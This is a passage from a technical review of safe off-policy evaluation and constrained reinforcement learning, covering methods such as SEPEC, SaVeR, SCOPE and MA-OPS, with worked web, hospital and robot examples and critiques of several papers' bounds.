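where n is the number of visits, r(a) the average reward of action a and σ(a) its standard deviation. Nobody knows r and σ beforehand, so SEPEC replaces them with the same upper bounds for every action. It minimises

Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)]² / b(a)

subject to the same floors as before. Wan and colleagues prove that no other safe design has a lower worst-case variance. They also prove that no single design is best for every set of rewards.

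In their example, the baseline's probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the candidate's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both policies take the third action equally often, so its reward cannot affect the difference between them, and without a safety constraint the analyst should never take it. The table adds a constraint with α = 0.2. The last column assumes all three actions have the same average reward and noise.

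| Behaviour policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Data needed, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 40% | 10% | 50% | 3.1 |
| 80% baseline, 20% candidate | 34% | 16% | 50% | 2.3 |
| SEPEC | 32% | 28% | 40% | 1.7 |
| No constraint | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

Water-filling happens to give the same probabilities as SEPEC here, but the two differ with α = 0.5. Water-filling then takes each action a third of the time, while SEPEC takes the first two actions 37.5% of the time each and needs 11% less data.

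SEPEC can also measure the candidate alone, with π(a) in place of the difference. Without a safety constraint, the best probabilities are then proportional to π(a) × √(r(a)² + σ(a)²). (The paper's formula omits the square root.)

If the company already has records, it can use them to narrow the range of plausible rewards and so relax the floors. With importance sampling, the records don't otherwise change the design, because each one adds a separate term to the estimate. With a linear model of rewards, the design also needs fewer visits to combinations of features that the records already cover well.

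When visitors differ, a company without prior knowledge must apply the floors to each type of visitor separately, because one type might account for all the sales. With enough prior knowledge, the company can take more risk with some types and make up for it with others.

Wan and colleagues tested SEPEC in simulations with 2,000 runs per setting. The simplest setting had ten actions, 500 visits and 100 earlier records. SEPEC's loss from safety violations was negligible. It had lower errors than mixing the candidate with the baseline or using an earlier version of Zhu and Kveton's design, and it detected real improvements more often. When the constraint was very strict, uniform exploration and an even split between candidate and baseline were both slightly more accurate than SEPEC, but risky. The constraint reduced accuracy least in the linear problems, where data on one action also helps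 estimate the value of others.

The safety result depended on an unusually accurate prior. In the ten-action simulation, the method's prior for each action was centred on that action's true average reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rewards had a standard deviation of 3, so the average of ten records has a standard error of about 0.95. Nearly all the information about safety therefore came from the prior, and a company with a less accurate prior could break the constraint more often.

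### Adapting the design during data collection

Both designs stay fixed during data collection, so they are easy to run but can't adapt to the data. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) develop an adaptive method, SaVeR (Safe Variance Reduction), that also handles multi-step episodes. It adds a safety constraint to their earlier ReVar algorithm.

SaVeR measures safety with a second quantity, which may differ from the reward. For a web page, the reward could be sales and the safety quantity the share of visitors who do not complain. Let W(b) be the expected total of this quantity in an episode under policy b, with higher values being safer, and let W0 be the baseline's value, which the learner knows. The aim is to choose behaviour policies b₁, b₂, … that minimise the expected squared error

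E[ (estimate − V(π))² ]

subject to

W(b₁) + … + W(bₖ) ≥ (1 − α) × k × W0 for every k.

This is the conservative constraint, applied to W, whereas the fixed designs above have to meet the bar on every visit.

The estimator averages the rewards of each state-action pair separately, then works backwards from the last step to calculate the target policy's value. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and has only the rewards and safety values to learn. A bandit has no transitions, but a hospital would have to know in advance how likely each treatment is to move a patient from one condition to another. Errors in estimated transition probabilities would add to the error of the estimate, and their analysis doesn't include them.

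Before each of the K episodes, SaVeR calculates a lower bound on its safety budget and follows a three-way rule:

1. If the bound is negative, play the baseline.
2. If the bound is zero or more and this is one of the first √K episodes, explore.
3. If the bound is zero or more and the first √K episodes are over, play the policy that reduces variance most.

With 10,000 episodes, exploration can happen only in the first 100. Exploration is necessary because the variance-reducing policy may rarely take an action with predictable rewards, which leaves that action's safety value uncertain. In the third case, SaVeR estimates the ideal design as ReVar does, then takes whichever action is furthest behind its ideal share.

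The rule as printed can violate the safety constraint because it checks the budget before an episode, while Conservative UCB calculates what would remain afterwards. If the web company used sales as its safety measure, its budget would be zero at the first visit, and the rule would allow a page that never works. The budget would then fall to −0.45 and stay below zero until the ninth default visit. Mukherjee and colleagues' theorem limits the number of episodes in which the estimated budget is negative, but this limit grows in proportion to the amount of data. Using Conservative UCB's check instead would fix this flaw in the rule.

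### An example where safety permanently reduces accuracy

Mukherjee and colleagues use a three-action bandit to show that no safe method can always come close to the unconstrained ideal. The target policy takes each action a third of the time.

| Action | Safety value | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Safer | 0.5 + α | 0.001 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0.25 |

Without a constraint, each action's share should be proportional to its standard deviation, since the target probabilities are equal. The standard deviations are about 0.032, 0.032 and 0.5, so the unsafe action gets 0.5/0.563, or 89% of the samples. (The paper's own calculation uses variances instead of standard deviations, which gives 99%.)

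With α = 0.1, the average safety value must be at least 0.45. Each unsafe sample falls short of this minimum by 0.45, and each sample of the safer action exceeds it by 0.15, so at most a quarter of the samples can be unsafe. The estimate also requires some samples of the baseline action, which exceeds the minimum by only 0.05. The best safe design allocates 4% of the samples to the baseline action and 24% to the unsafe action.

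Four other designs provide a comparison. The last column shows how much data each needs to match the accuracy of the unconstrained ideal.

| Design, α = 0.1 | Baseline action | Safer action | Unsafe action | Average safety value | Relative data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained ideal | 5.6% | 5.6% | 89% | 0.06 | 1 |
| Target policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Best safe design | 4% | 72% | 24% | 0.45 | 3.3 |
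| Target mixed with baseline | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.45 | 6.3 |
| Three-way rule, variances known | 89% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.45 | 8.3 |

The constraint therefore requires at least 3.3 times as much data for the same accuracy. SaVeR's three-way rule does worse, even with perfect knowledge of the variances, because it rebuilds its budget by playing the baseline, when the safer action would rebuild it three times as fast. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula for the best safe design, but for a bandit with known variances and safety values, a computer can find it by solving a small optimisation problem.

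The factor of 3.3 depends heavily on α. It falls to 1.7 with α = 0.25 and rises to 27 with α = 0.01, where at most 3% of the samples can be unsafe. For small α the data requirement is roughly proportional to 1/α. (The safer action's value also changes with α in this example, but that has little effect when α is small.)

More data does not reduce the factor. After n samples, the ideal design has a squared error of 0.035/n and the best safe design has 0.117/n, so the gap is 0.082/n. Without a constraint, ReVar can get within a constant times n^(−3/2) of the ideal. For a safe method to do so here, that constant would have to be at least 0.082 × √n, which grows from 0.82 at 100 samples to 82 at a million, so no fixed constant is large enough for every n.

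In the earlier regret results, by contrast, the constraint added only a fixed amount of regret, because a learner looking for the best policy eventually stops taking bad actions. But an analyst evaluating a policy that takes an unsafe action has to keep sampling that action until the estimate is accurate enough.

### When a safe method can match the ideal

Mukherjee and colleagues add a "tractability" condition to exclude such examples. Let C be the largest share that the ideal design gives to any action, and let D be the fraction of the baseline's safety value that the least safe policy loses. They require about C × (n − √n) rounds of variance reduction to match the ideal closely. If every one of those rounds were as unsafe as possible, the constraint would hold only if

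C × (n − √n) × D ≤ α × n.

For large n, this means C × D can be at most α. When α = 0.1, for example, an action that loses everything could have an ideal share of no more than 10%. The constraint barely interferes with the ideal design in problems that meet this condition.

The condition printed in the paper is different:

√n ≥ (D/α) / (C × D/α − 1),

with the denominator required to be positive. The derivation divides an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. As a result, the printed condition applies only when C × D is greater than α, which are the cases it should exclude. In the three-action example, C is 0.89, D is 1 and α is 0.1, so the right-hand side is about 1.3. Any sample of two or more would satisfy the condition, although the paper uses this same example to show that the goal is impossible.

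### What SaVeR's error rate measures

The main theoretical result is that SaVeR's regret, meaning its excess squared error, shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the three-action example, because Mukherjee and colleagues now compare SaVeR with a safe ideal that knows the variances but follows the same three-way rule, rather than with the unconstrained ideal.

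For both methods, the leading terms of the error bound are

M²/n + (M²/n) × (32 × M_total × L × S × A² + H)².

Here M²/n is the error of the unconstrained ideal, L is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. M_total is the sum of M over all states. H measures how much of the baseline the constraint requires and is proportional to 1/α. The second term therefore contains the constraint's effect on accuracy. It cancels when one bound is subtracted from the other, leaving only the extra error from not knowing the variances. In the three-action example, both methods would eventually need 8.3 times as much data as the unconstrained ideal, but SaVeR's regret would still be small.

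Regret is also measured against an upper bound on the safe ideal's error, not the actual error. The bound is loose. In the three-action example, the squared bracket is above 600, so a method could have far more error than the safe ideal and still have low regret. The theorem also requires a lot of data. For a problem with 15 states, two actions and four steps, n must exceed 1.8 million before multiplying by a logarithmic factor.

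Mukherjee and colleagues also give a lower bound of order n^(−3/2) on the regret, adapting the argument that Yang and colleagues used for learning. For a uniform target policy, it is proportional to the larger of

ξ/n^(3/2) and H₁² × ξ²/n^(3/2),

where ξ depends on the size of the problem. It is A^(1/3) for a bandit and √(SAL²) for an MDP. The hardness constant is

H₁ = (αW0 + Δ) / (αW0) = 1 + Δ/(αW0),

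where Δ is the safety value of the ideal design minus that of the baseline.

For a positive Δ, the formula gives a smaller H₁ as α increases, as one would expect from a looser constraint, although the paper remarks that H₁ increases with α. With W0 = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, H₁ falls from 21 at α = 0.01 to 3 at α = 0.1.

The sign of Δ is a more serious difficulty. Δ is negative when the ideal design is less safe than the baseline, which is when the constraint matters most. In the three-action example, Δ is −0.44, which makes H₁ about −7.8. The appendix defines Δ as an absolute value, which makes H₁ about 9.8, but then uses the signed difference in the proof. With either definition, H₁ is also large when the ideal design is much safer than the baseline, even though the constraint would not restrict that design. H₁ is therefore an unreliable measure of a problem's difficulty.

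The proof also ends with the smaller of the two terms, while the theorem uses the larger. If the smaller one is correct and H₁ is at least 1, the bound is ξ/n^(3/2), the same as without a safety constraint. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the upper and lower bounds can't be compared directly because they use different benchmarks. They conjecture that the lower bound also holds for the benchmark they use for SaVeR.

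### SaVeR's experiments

The four experiments compare SaVeR with the safe ideal and with "safe on-policy" sampling, which runs the target policy when the safety budget is positive and the baseline when the budget is negative. The two bandit experiments also include SEPEC. The paper presents the results as graphs of the squared error and the safety budget.

The first experiment used a bandit whose safety values were the same as its average rewards. The baseline action had an average reward of 0.5 and the best action 0.9, both with almost no noise. Ten other actions had average rewards between 0.02 and 0.03, with a variance of 40. The target policy took each of the two good actions 40% of the time and each of the others 2%. SaVeR had a lower error than SEPEC and safe on-policy sampling as the number of rounds grew. It also used nearly all of its safety budget, while the other two left a large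 surplus.

This case favoured an adaptive method because the variances differed by a factor of 400,000 and SEPEC's design treats all actions as equally noisy. SEPEC also used importance weights, so part of the difference in results comes from the estimator. The target policy's average safety value was about 0.57, above the baseline's 0.5, so the company could have run it directly without breaking the constraint on average. The result therefore shows that SaVeR can use spare budget to improve accuracy, but it provides less evidence about the harder case where the target policy is unsafe.

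Mukherjee and colleagues explain that SaVeR took the best action often enough to offset the unsafe ones. But the rule as stated gives that action an ideal share of only about 0.3%, so most of the budget would have to come from the baseline.

The second experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens website, with 30 films as the actions and 8,000 rounds. The target policy again took each of two actions 40% of the time. SaVeR's error fell faster than that of SEPEC or safe on-policy sampling, and SaVeR took the baseline action less often than SEPEC.

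The third experiment set α = 0.25 and used a four-level tree with 15 states and two actions per state. In every state, the target policy's probabilities and the reward variances were the same as in the earlier ReVar test. SaVeR eventually matched the safe ideal. The main text reports that SaVeR had a lower error than safe on-policy sampling, while the appendix describes the two as comparable.

The last experiment, again with α = 0.25, used a four-by-four grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The target policy moved right or down 90% of the time. Because several paths lead to the same square, the formula for the ideal design no longer applies, so SaVeR used an approximation. SaVeR's error still fell faster than that of safe on-policy sampling and matched that of the ideal safe design, which relied on the same approximation.

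## Evaluation designs that cost less than running the new policy

The designs in the previous section limit harm relative to the baseline, and some need several times as much data as a result. A company that has already decided to try its new policy on real visitors accepts the harm of that trial, so it can use the new policy as its reference point and look for the same accuracy with less harm. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for this case called SCOPE. It looks for a low-variance behaviour policy whose expected cost is at most (1 + ε) times that of the target policy, where the user chooses ε.

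### One small problem per state

SCOPE uses per-decision importance sampling and solves a separate problem for each state and time step. Let π(a) be the target policy's probability of action a in that state and b(a) the behaviour policy's. The method chooses b to minimise

Σ π(a)² × m(a) / b(a)

subject to

Σ b(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 + ε) × C.

Here m(a) is the mean square of the estimated reward from action a onwards, c(a) is the behaviour policy's expected cost from that action onwards, and C is the target policy's cost from the same state. The first sum, minus the square of the target policy's value, is the variance of the estimate. Each term in the sum is a constant divided by a probability, so the sum is convex, and the cost limit is linear. Standard software can solve the problem because any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum.

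Both m(a) and c(a) depend on how the behaviour policy acts later in the episode, so the calculation starts at the last step and uses each step's solution to compute m and c for the step before.

The target policy's own probabilities always satisfy the limit. At the last step, their cost is exactly C. At an earlier step, the behaviour policy already chosen for the rest of the episode has at most (1 + ε) times the cost the target policy would have. If costs are never negative, following the target policy for one step and then switching to the behaviour policy therefore also stays within the limit.

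The bound on the variance follows in the same way. At the last step, SCOPE departs from the target policy's probabilities only if that lowers the variance. One step earlier, using the target policy's probabilities followed by SCOPE's last step gives a variance no higher than using the target policy for both steps, and SCOPE's own choice does at least as well. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the variance never exceeds that of running the target policy, as long as m, c and C are exact.

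Because SCOPE works backwards, a late step may use its whole cost allowance for a tiny gain in accuracy, leaving less for an earlier step where it would have helped more. SCOPE can therefore miss the most accurate design within the limit, although it still does no worse than on-policy evaluation.

### Counting episodes and counting harm

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE in two gridworlds. Its average cost per episode was 0.86 and 0.85 times that of on-policy evaluation, compared with 1.60 and 1.59 times for the best unconstrained design. They report that SCOPE needed 425 units of cost to match the accuracy that on-policy evaluation reaches with 1,000, while the unconstrained design needed 880. The difference between the two designs is smaller in an appendix, at 472 versus 738 units in one gridworld and 487 versus 765 in the other.

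Dividing the total costs in the appendix by the cost per episode gives the rough number of episodes. The results for the first gridworld are below.

| Design | Episodes for the same accuracy | Cost per episode | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Unconstrained | 461 | 1.60 | 738 |
| SCOPE | 549 | 0.86 | 472 |

SCOPE needs 19% more episodes than the unconstrained design but causes 36% less harm. The unconstrained design is slightly more accurate per episode, so it would be the better choice if episodes were expensive and harmless.

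On five simulated robots, SCOPE matched the accuracy of on-policy evaluation at 25% to 58% lower cost. On three of the five, the unconstrained design had a higher cost than on-policy evaluation, although it was meant to save data.

A web example shows how this can happen. Suppose a target policy shows two pages equally often, and each page sells to a quarter of its visitors. The first page sells an item for 2 and draws complaints from 1% of visitors, while the second sells an item for 6 and draws complaints from 9%. The second page's large sales cause most of the variance, so the unconstrained design shows it to 75% of visitors. This design needs 750 visits to match the precision of 1,000 visits under the target policy, but it produces about 53 complaints instead of 50. With ε = 0.1, the company shows the second page to 56% of visitors, needs 893 visits and receives 49 complaints. With ε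 = 0, it could only run the target policy.

### When the target policy is itself dangerous

SCOPE's limit becomes looser as the target policy becomes more harmful. Suppose a hospital's standard dose of a drug injures 1% of patients and a new dose injures 20%, though nobody knows this yet. The target policy would give the new dose to 80% of patients and the standard dose to the rest, injuring 16.2% overall. With ε = 0.1, SCOPE allows injuries to up to 17.8% of patients. It could therefore satisfy its constraint while injuring 178 of the first 1,000 patients, compared with 10 under the standard dose.

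The hospital could instead set a limit relative to the baseline, as SaVeR does. If it allows at most a tenth more injuries than the baseline, it can give the new dose to only one patient in 190. It then expects 11 injuries among the first 1,000 patients.

That protection makes the evaluation slow. If outcomes vary equally under both doses and the hospital averages each dose separately, it needs about 122 times as many patients as it would under the target policy to reach the same accuracy. To match a 1,000-patient trial of the target policy, it needs about 122,000 patients, of whom 640 receive the new dose. The new dose then causes about 122 additional injuries, compared with 152 in the 1,000-patient trial. For a fixed accuracy, the baseline limit therefore mainly spreads the harm over a longer period.

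The hospital would have good reason to stop much earlier, though. After 4,000 patients, about 21 would have received the new dose and about four of them would have been injured, which would be very unlikely if the new dose were as safe as the old one. In the on-policy trial, about 160 of the first 1,000 patients would be injured.

Adding the baseline limit to SCOPE's problem at each step would keep the problem convex. But the target policy's probabilities might violate the new limit, so the proof that the variance never exceeds the on-policy variance would no longer work.

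### When the data behind the design are thin

Nobody knows m, c and C in advance, so SCOPE estimates them from existing records. Errors in these estimates do not by themselves bias the evaluation, because the importance weights use the behaviour policy's actual probabilities. But the errors can still raise the variance above the on-policy level or push the true cost over the limit. The design might also drop an action entirely if it happened to earn nothing in a small set of records, and that lack of coverage would bias the result.

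Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy when there are too few records. This avoids using a badly designed behaviour policy, but it exposes people to the new policy when the least is known about it. An organisation that doubts the new policy's safety could instead run the baseline policy with a little exploration.

### What to do with different amounts of knowledge

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out which behaviour policy is best for a bandit, depending on how much the designer knows about the problem. It assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, the analyst uses importance sampling, and the behaviour policy covers every action it needs to.

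| What the designer knows | Best behaviour policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every action equally often |
| Success rates only | More often for actions with higher success rates |
| Target policy only | The target policy itself |
| Both | In proportion to π(a) × √r(a) |

The first three are best in the worst case over whatever the designer doesn't know. The third result shows when on-policy evaluation is a sensible default. On-policy evaluation has a variance of at most 1/4 per observation, the most that any 0-or-1 reward can have. Any other behaviour policy has an average squared importance weight above 1, so its variance exceeds 1/4 for some success rate shared by all actions.

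In the last row, r(a) is the action's success rate. The row's formula is the same as SEPEC's without a safety constraint, because the mean square of a 0-or-1 reward equals its mean. The design is at least as accurate as running the target policy and earns at least as much reward while it collects the data, because it moves probability towards actions that succeed more often. It offers no improvement if the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, because the best design is then the policy itself.

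In one of their examples, two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the target policy takes the worse one with probability 0.9. The best design takes it with probability 0.75, which raises the success rate during data collection from 18% to 30% and reduces the data needed for the evaluation by 24%. This improvement is again relative to the target policy, since a baseline that always took the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

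The design needs reasonably accurate success rates. Suppose the target policy takes the better action with probability 0.9, but the designer swaps the two actions' success rates. The formula then gives the better action a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.96, and the evaluation needs about twice as much data as running the target policy. In simulations by Douglas and colleagues, the error also exceeded that of on-policy evaluation when the predictions were noisy enough.

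The remedy is to pull each prediction towards the average for that type of user. If noise causes half of the variation among predictions, each prediction moves halfway to that average. With this correction, the simulated designs had lower error than on-policy evaluation at all the noise levels tested and earned more reward.

A company may also want to evaluate several policies with the same data. For a known set of possible targets, Douglas and colleagues replace π(a) with the square root of its mean square across the targets. If two equally likely targets take an action with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, the design uses 0.5 instead of the average of 0.4, because too little data on that action would hurt the second target's estimate most. In *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) prove that in multi-step problems, under certain conditions,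 a single behaviour policy can evaluate every target more accurately than running each one, with many times fewer samples.

### Designing for a simulator that may be wrong

The robust data-collection method of Chen and colleagues addresses errors in the simulator used to design the behaviour policy. It alternates between changing the simulated environment to maximise the variance and changing the behaviour policy to reduce it. An optional penalty keeps the environment close to the original simulator.

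They prove that after n rounds the worst-case variance is within a constant times 1/√n of the best achievable, plus the average error of the first search. The constant grows as C^(2T) × T³, where T is the number of steps and C is the largest importance ratio for a single action. With ten steps, C = 1.5 and the other factors set to 1, getting within one unit of variance takes about 22 trillion rounds. The theorem also requires the first search to come close to the worst environment, but they prove only that this search converges to a point where small changes no longer help. The theorem covers a simple class of policies, but the experiments used neural networks.

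The experiments compared four methods on randomly generated problems and an inventory problem, with 900 runs for each value. When each method was tested in the environment its adversary found for it, variance increased more for two earlier variance-reducing designs than for on-policy evaluation, so a design that saves data in the simulator may save less in use. The robust design had lower variance than on-policy evaluation in a shared altered environment, though the researchers chose that environment to be difficult for on-policy evaluation. The robust design sets no limit on harm, and the policy that best withstands simulator errors could still be dangerous to run.

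### Buying data from policies that already run

Sometimes an organisation can't deploy a new behaviour policy but can collect more data from several existing ones, each with its own price per observation. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) studies how to divide a budget among these existing policies.

Suppose one policy shows the alternative page on 10% of visits and costs 1 per visit, while another shows it on half of visits and costs 3 per visit. A budget of 300 buys 300 visits under the first policy, 30 of them to the alternative, or 100 visits under the second, 50 of them to the alternative. The second is better value for evaluating a policy that always shows the alternative, but the first is better for evaluating one that mostly shows the default page.

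The algorithm starts with a few observations from each policy and estimates how much one more observation from each would reduce the variance. It then buys from the affordable policy with the largest reduction per unit of price. With several target policies, it concentrates on the one with the highest variance. Early estimates may undervalue a policy that covers a rare action, so whenever the combined coverage falls too low, the algorithm buys from the policy it has used least.

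Biswas and Zhu prove that, as the budget grows, the proportions of data collected from each policy converge to the optimal proportions, and the final estimate reaches the lowest variance attainable with them. The result requires accurate estimates of the rewards and their variances. Individual policies may leave out some actions, as long as the optimal mixture covers every action the target policies take.

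In simulations and a partly synthetic test based on an AIDS drug trial, the algorithm did better than standard ways of dividing the budget. It matched the final accuracy of a planner that repeatedly solved for the best whole-number allocation, with far less computation. It also stayed accurate when data collection stopped early, because it never delays collecting useful data on the assumption that the budget will grow.

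The prices can measure something other than money. If a company set each policy's price to its expected number of complaints per visit, it could use the same rule to seek the most accuracy per complaint. It would have to know the complaint rates beforehand, which is realistic for policies already in use. SCOPE instead limits the harm of each episode, so its total harm still depends on how many episodes the evaluation takes.

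## Learning under an absolute safety limit

Sometimes the harm that worries an organisation is not part of the reward, such as complaints or collisions, and the organisation sets a fixed limit on it. The first section called this problem a constrained MDP. Each step produces a reward and a cost, and an episode has H steps. If V(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

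maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where b is the limit. A delivery robot will serve as the example. Its episodes have 20 steps, it earns up to 1 per step for progress, and every step in which it bumps into something costs 1. The operator accepts an average of three bumps per episode, so b = 3.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

The learner has to estimate where each action leads, so it can't find the best policy exactly. Researchers therefore set one of two goals. Let π* be the best policy within the limit and ε a permitted error. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner must return a policy π that satisfies, with high probability,

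V(π) ≥ V(π*) − ε and C(π) ≤ b + ε.

Strict feasibility keeps the condition on reward but requires C(π) ≤ b. With ε = 1, the relaxed goal allows the robot to average four bumps instead of three, and its operator may not consider the extra bump a small violation. The operator could also set a smaller tolerance for bumps than for reward.

Many of the algorithms find the policy with the highest reward minus a weight times cost. They raise the weight if that policy exceeds the limit, lower it otherwise, and repeat. Suppose the robot has a fast route with four bumps and a slow one with two. The fast route is best when the weight is low and the slow one when it is high, so the weight moves back and forth. The algorithm then returns a mixture, which picks one of these policies at random at the start of each episode. If both are equally likely, the robot averages exactly three bumps.

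### The safety margin

The safety margin m measures how far below the limit the safest policy can stay:

m = b − (lowest C(π) of any policy).

If the most careful policy averages one bump per episode, m is 2. Papers call m the Slater constant.

Nobody knows m in advance, but a baseline can provide a lower bound on it. If the operator knows that the current policy averages at most 2.5 bumps, m is at least 0.5. The true margin may be much larger. In the earlier web example, the default page drew complaints from 2% of visitors and the limit was 3%, so the baseline's margin was one percentage point. A blank page draws no complaints, so the true margin was three points.

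### Why strictness takes more data

To return a policy that meets the limit despite estimation errors, the learner aims for a slightly stricter limit, b − Δ. This costs some reward, and the safety margin determines how much. Take the best policy under the original limit, but follow the safest policy instead in a random fraction Δ/m of episodes. The expected cost is then at most

(1 − Δ/m) × b + (Δ/m) × (b − m) = b − Δ.

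An episode can earn at most H in reward, so switching to the safest policy loses at most H, and the mixture loses at most HΔ/m on average. The best policy under the stricter limit does at least as well as the mixture.

The learner sets Δ = εm/(2H) to keep that loss below ε/2. It must then estimate costs to within about εm/H, whereas relaxed feasibility only requires estimates to within about ε. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so strict feasibility takes about H²/m² times as much data.

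*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that strict feasibility takes more samples than relaxed feasibility in discounted problems where the learner can use a simulator to sample any state and action. With S states, A actions and H = 1/(1 − γ), relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, and strict feasibility takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²m²). The paper also proves a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H²/m².

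A learner on a real system has to reach each state by acting. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtained the same two formulas for this case, counted in episodes. Their relaxed bound equals the known minimum for problems with no constraint, so a limit that tolerates small violations requires almost no extra data. They take their lower bound for the strict case from the simulator result, but in their short argument they don't address the fact that the simulator bound counts single steps rather than episodes.

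The table applies the formulas to the robot with ε = 1, 25 states and 4 actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Relaxed | Strict, m = 2 | Strict, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the learner aims for | 3.5 | 2.95 | 2.9875 |
| Factor H²/m² | None | 100 | 1,600 |
| Episodes | 800,000 | 80 million | 1.28 billion |

The algorithm needs a value for m to choose Δ. If the true margin is 2 but the operator can only guarantee the baseline's 0.5, using 0.5 makes learning take 16 times as long as necessary. Estimating the margin first usually takes far fewer samples. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two with about SAH³/m² samples from a simulator, or 200,000 in this example.

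The same factor appears in other settings. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, study problems with too many states to list, where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. Their upper bound for strict feasibility is again H²/m² times their bound for relaxed feasibility. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study systems that run indefinitely, with reward, cost and m all measured per step. In this setting, strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by 1/m², and they prove that this factor is unavoidable.

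Adding more limits widens the gap between the sample bounds for strict and relaxed feasibility. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of limits under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. With three limits instead of one, the relaxed bound is 3 times as large and the strict bound 27 times as large. The paper has no matching lower bound, so a better algorithm might reduce the difference.

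### A safe result from unsafe learning

All these bounds concern the final policy. During learning, estimation errors in Liu, Li and Yang's online algorithm can add up to about √(SAH³K) in excess cost over K episodes, while aiming for the stricter limit reduces the total by ΔK. The resulting bound on net excess first grows and then shrinks, like the shortfall in the earlier section on regret. For the robot with m = 2, it peaks at about 4 million bumps above the limit after 80 million episodes and returns to zero after 320 million.

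The algorithm then returns a mixture of all the policies it used. The mixture meets the limit on average, but an operator who deploys it will sometimes run an early policy that violates the limit.

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* distinguishes two ways of counting violations during learning.

Soft violation adds up the differences between cost and limit, so a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. Hard violation adds up only the amounts above the limit. If the limit is three bumps per episode and the robot alternates between policies that average two and four, its soft violation after 1,000 episodes is zero and its hard violation is 500. The 2026 paper cites an earlier result that hard violation can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero.

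### Learning without violations

To stay within the limit from the first episode, the learner needs a policy it already knows is safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the existence of a safe policy is not enough if the learner doesn't know which policy is safe.

With a known safe baseline, the learner can mix policies as EpsMix does, using costs instead of rewards. Let β be an upper bound on the baseline's expected cost and w an upper bound on the new policy's, with w above the limit b. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses the baseline with probability

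(w − b) / (w − β)

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most b. In the web example, nothing is known about a new page at first, so w is 100%. With a limit of 3% and a default page at 2%, the company can show the new page to one visitor in 98. Once the data bring w down to 8%, it can show the page to one visitor in six.

A baseline with a larger margin allows faster exploration. If the company used the blank page as its baseline, it could show the unknown page to three visitors in 100 from the start. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called MA-OPS. The algorithm first searches for a policy with a larger margin, using the mixing rule to stay safe, and then adopts that policy as its baseline.

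During the search, MA-OPS calculates an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin, m, and a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's margin. It stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, which guarantees a margin of at least m/2. The search takes on the order of 1/(dm) episodes, where d is the original baseline's margin.

The figure of 1/(dm) comes from a rough calculation. The learner needs about 1/m² trials to tell whether an action has margin m or violates the limit by a similar amount. The original baseline has a margin of only d, so the learner can safely try such an action in about a fraction d/m of the episodes. Collecting enough trials therefore takes about 1/m² divided by d/m, or 1/(dm), episodes.

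MA-OPS has regret of order √T/m + 1/(dm) over T episodes, and Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with zero violations can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The rewards may follow any pattern, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. Keeping the original baseline throughout gives a bound of order √T/d. In the web example, with d = 0.01, m = 0.03 and a million visits, the bound is about 37,000 lost successes for MA-OPS and 100,000 with the original baseline, ignoring constants and other factors. Never leaving the default page also loses 100,000 successes, so the choice of baseline could decide whether exploration is worthwhile here.

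As with EpsMix, the limit holds only on average over the random choice of policy, so a visitor who sees the new page may face a complaint risk far above 3%.

### Widening the set of safe policies

Mixing lets the learner try a policy whose safety is unproven, but only rarely. The learner can instead use only policies it can show to be safe from the data, and enlarge that set as its estimates improve. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) does this for continuous states and actions.

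The method starts with one or more known safe policies and a model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. For each policy, it calculates the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data. A new policy joins the safe set if it is similar enough to a safe one that the extra cost can't push the total over the limit.

Suppose the robot's only choice is its top speed, and going 0.1 metres per second faster adds at most one bump per episode. If the data show that the robot averages at most 2 bumps at 0.5 metres per second, it may try any speed up to 0.6. Trips at 0.6 might then show that it averages at most 2.4 bumps at that speed, which would permit speeds up to 0.66.

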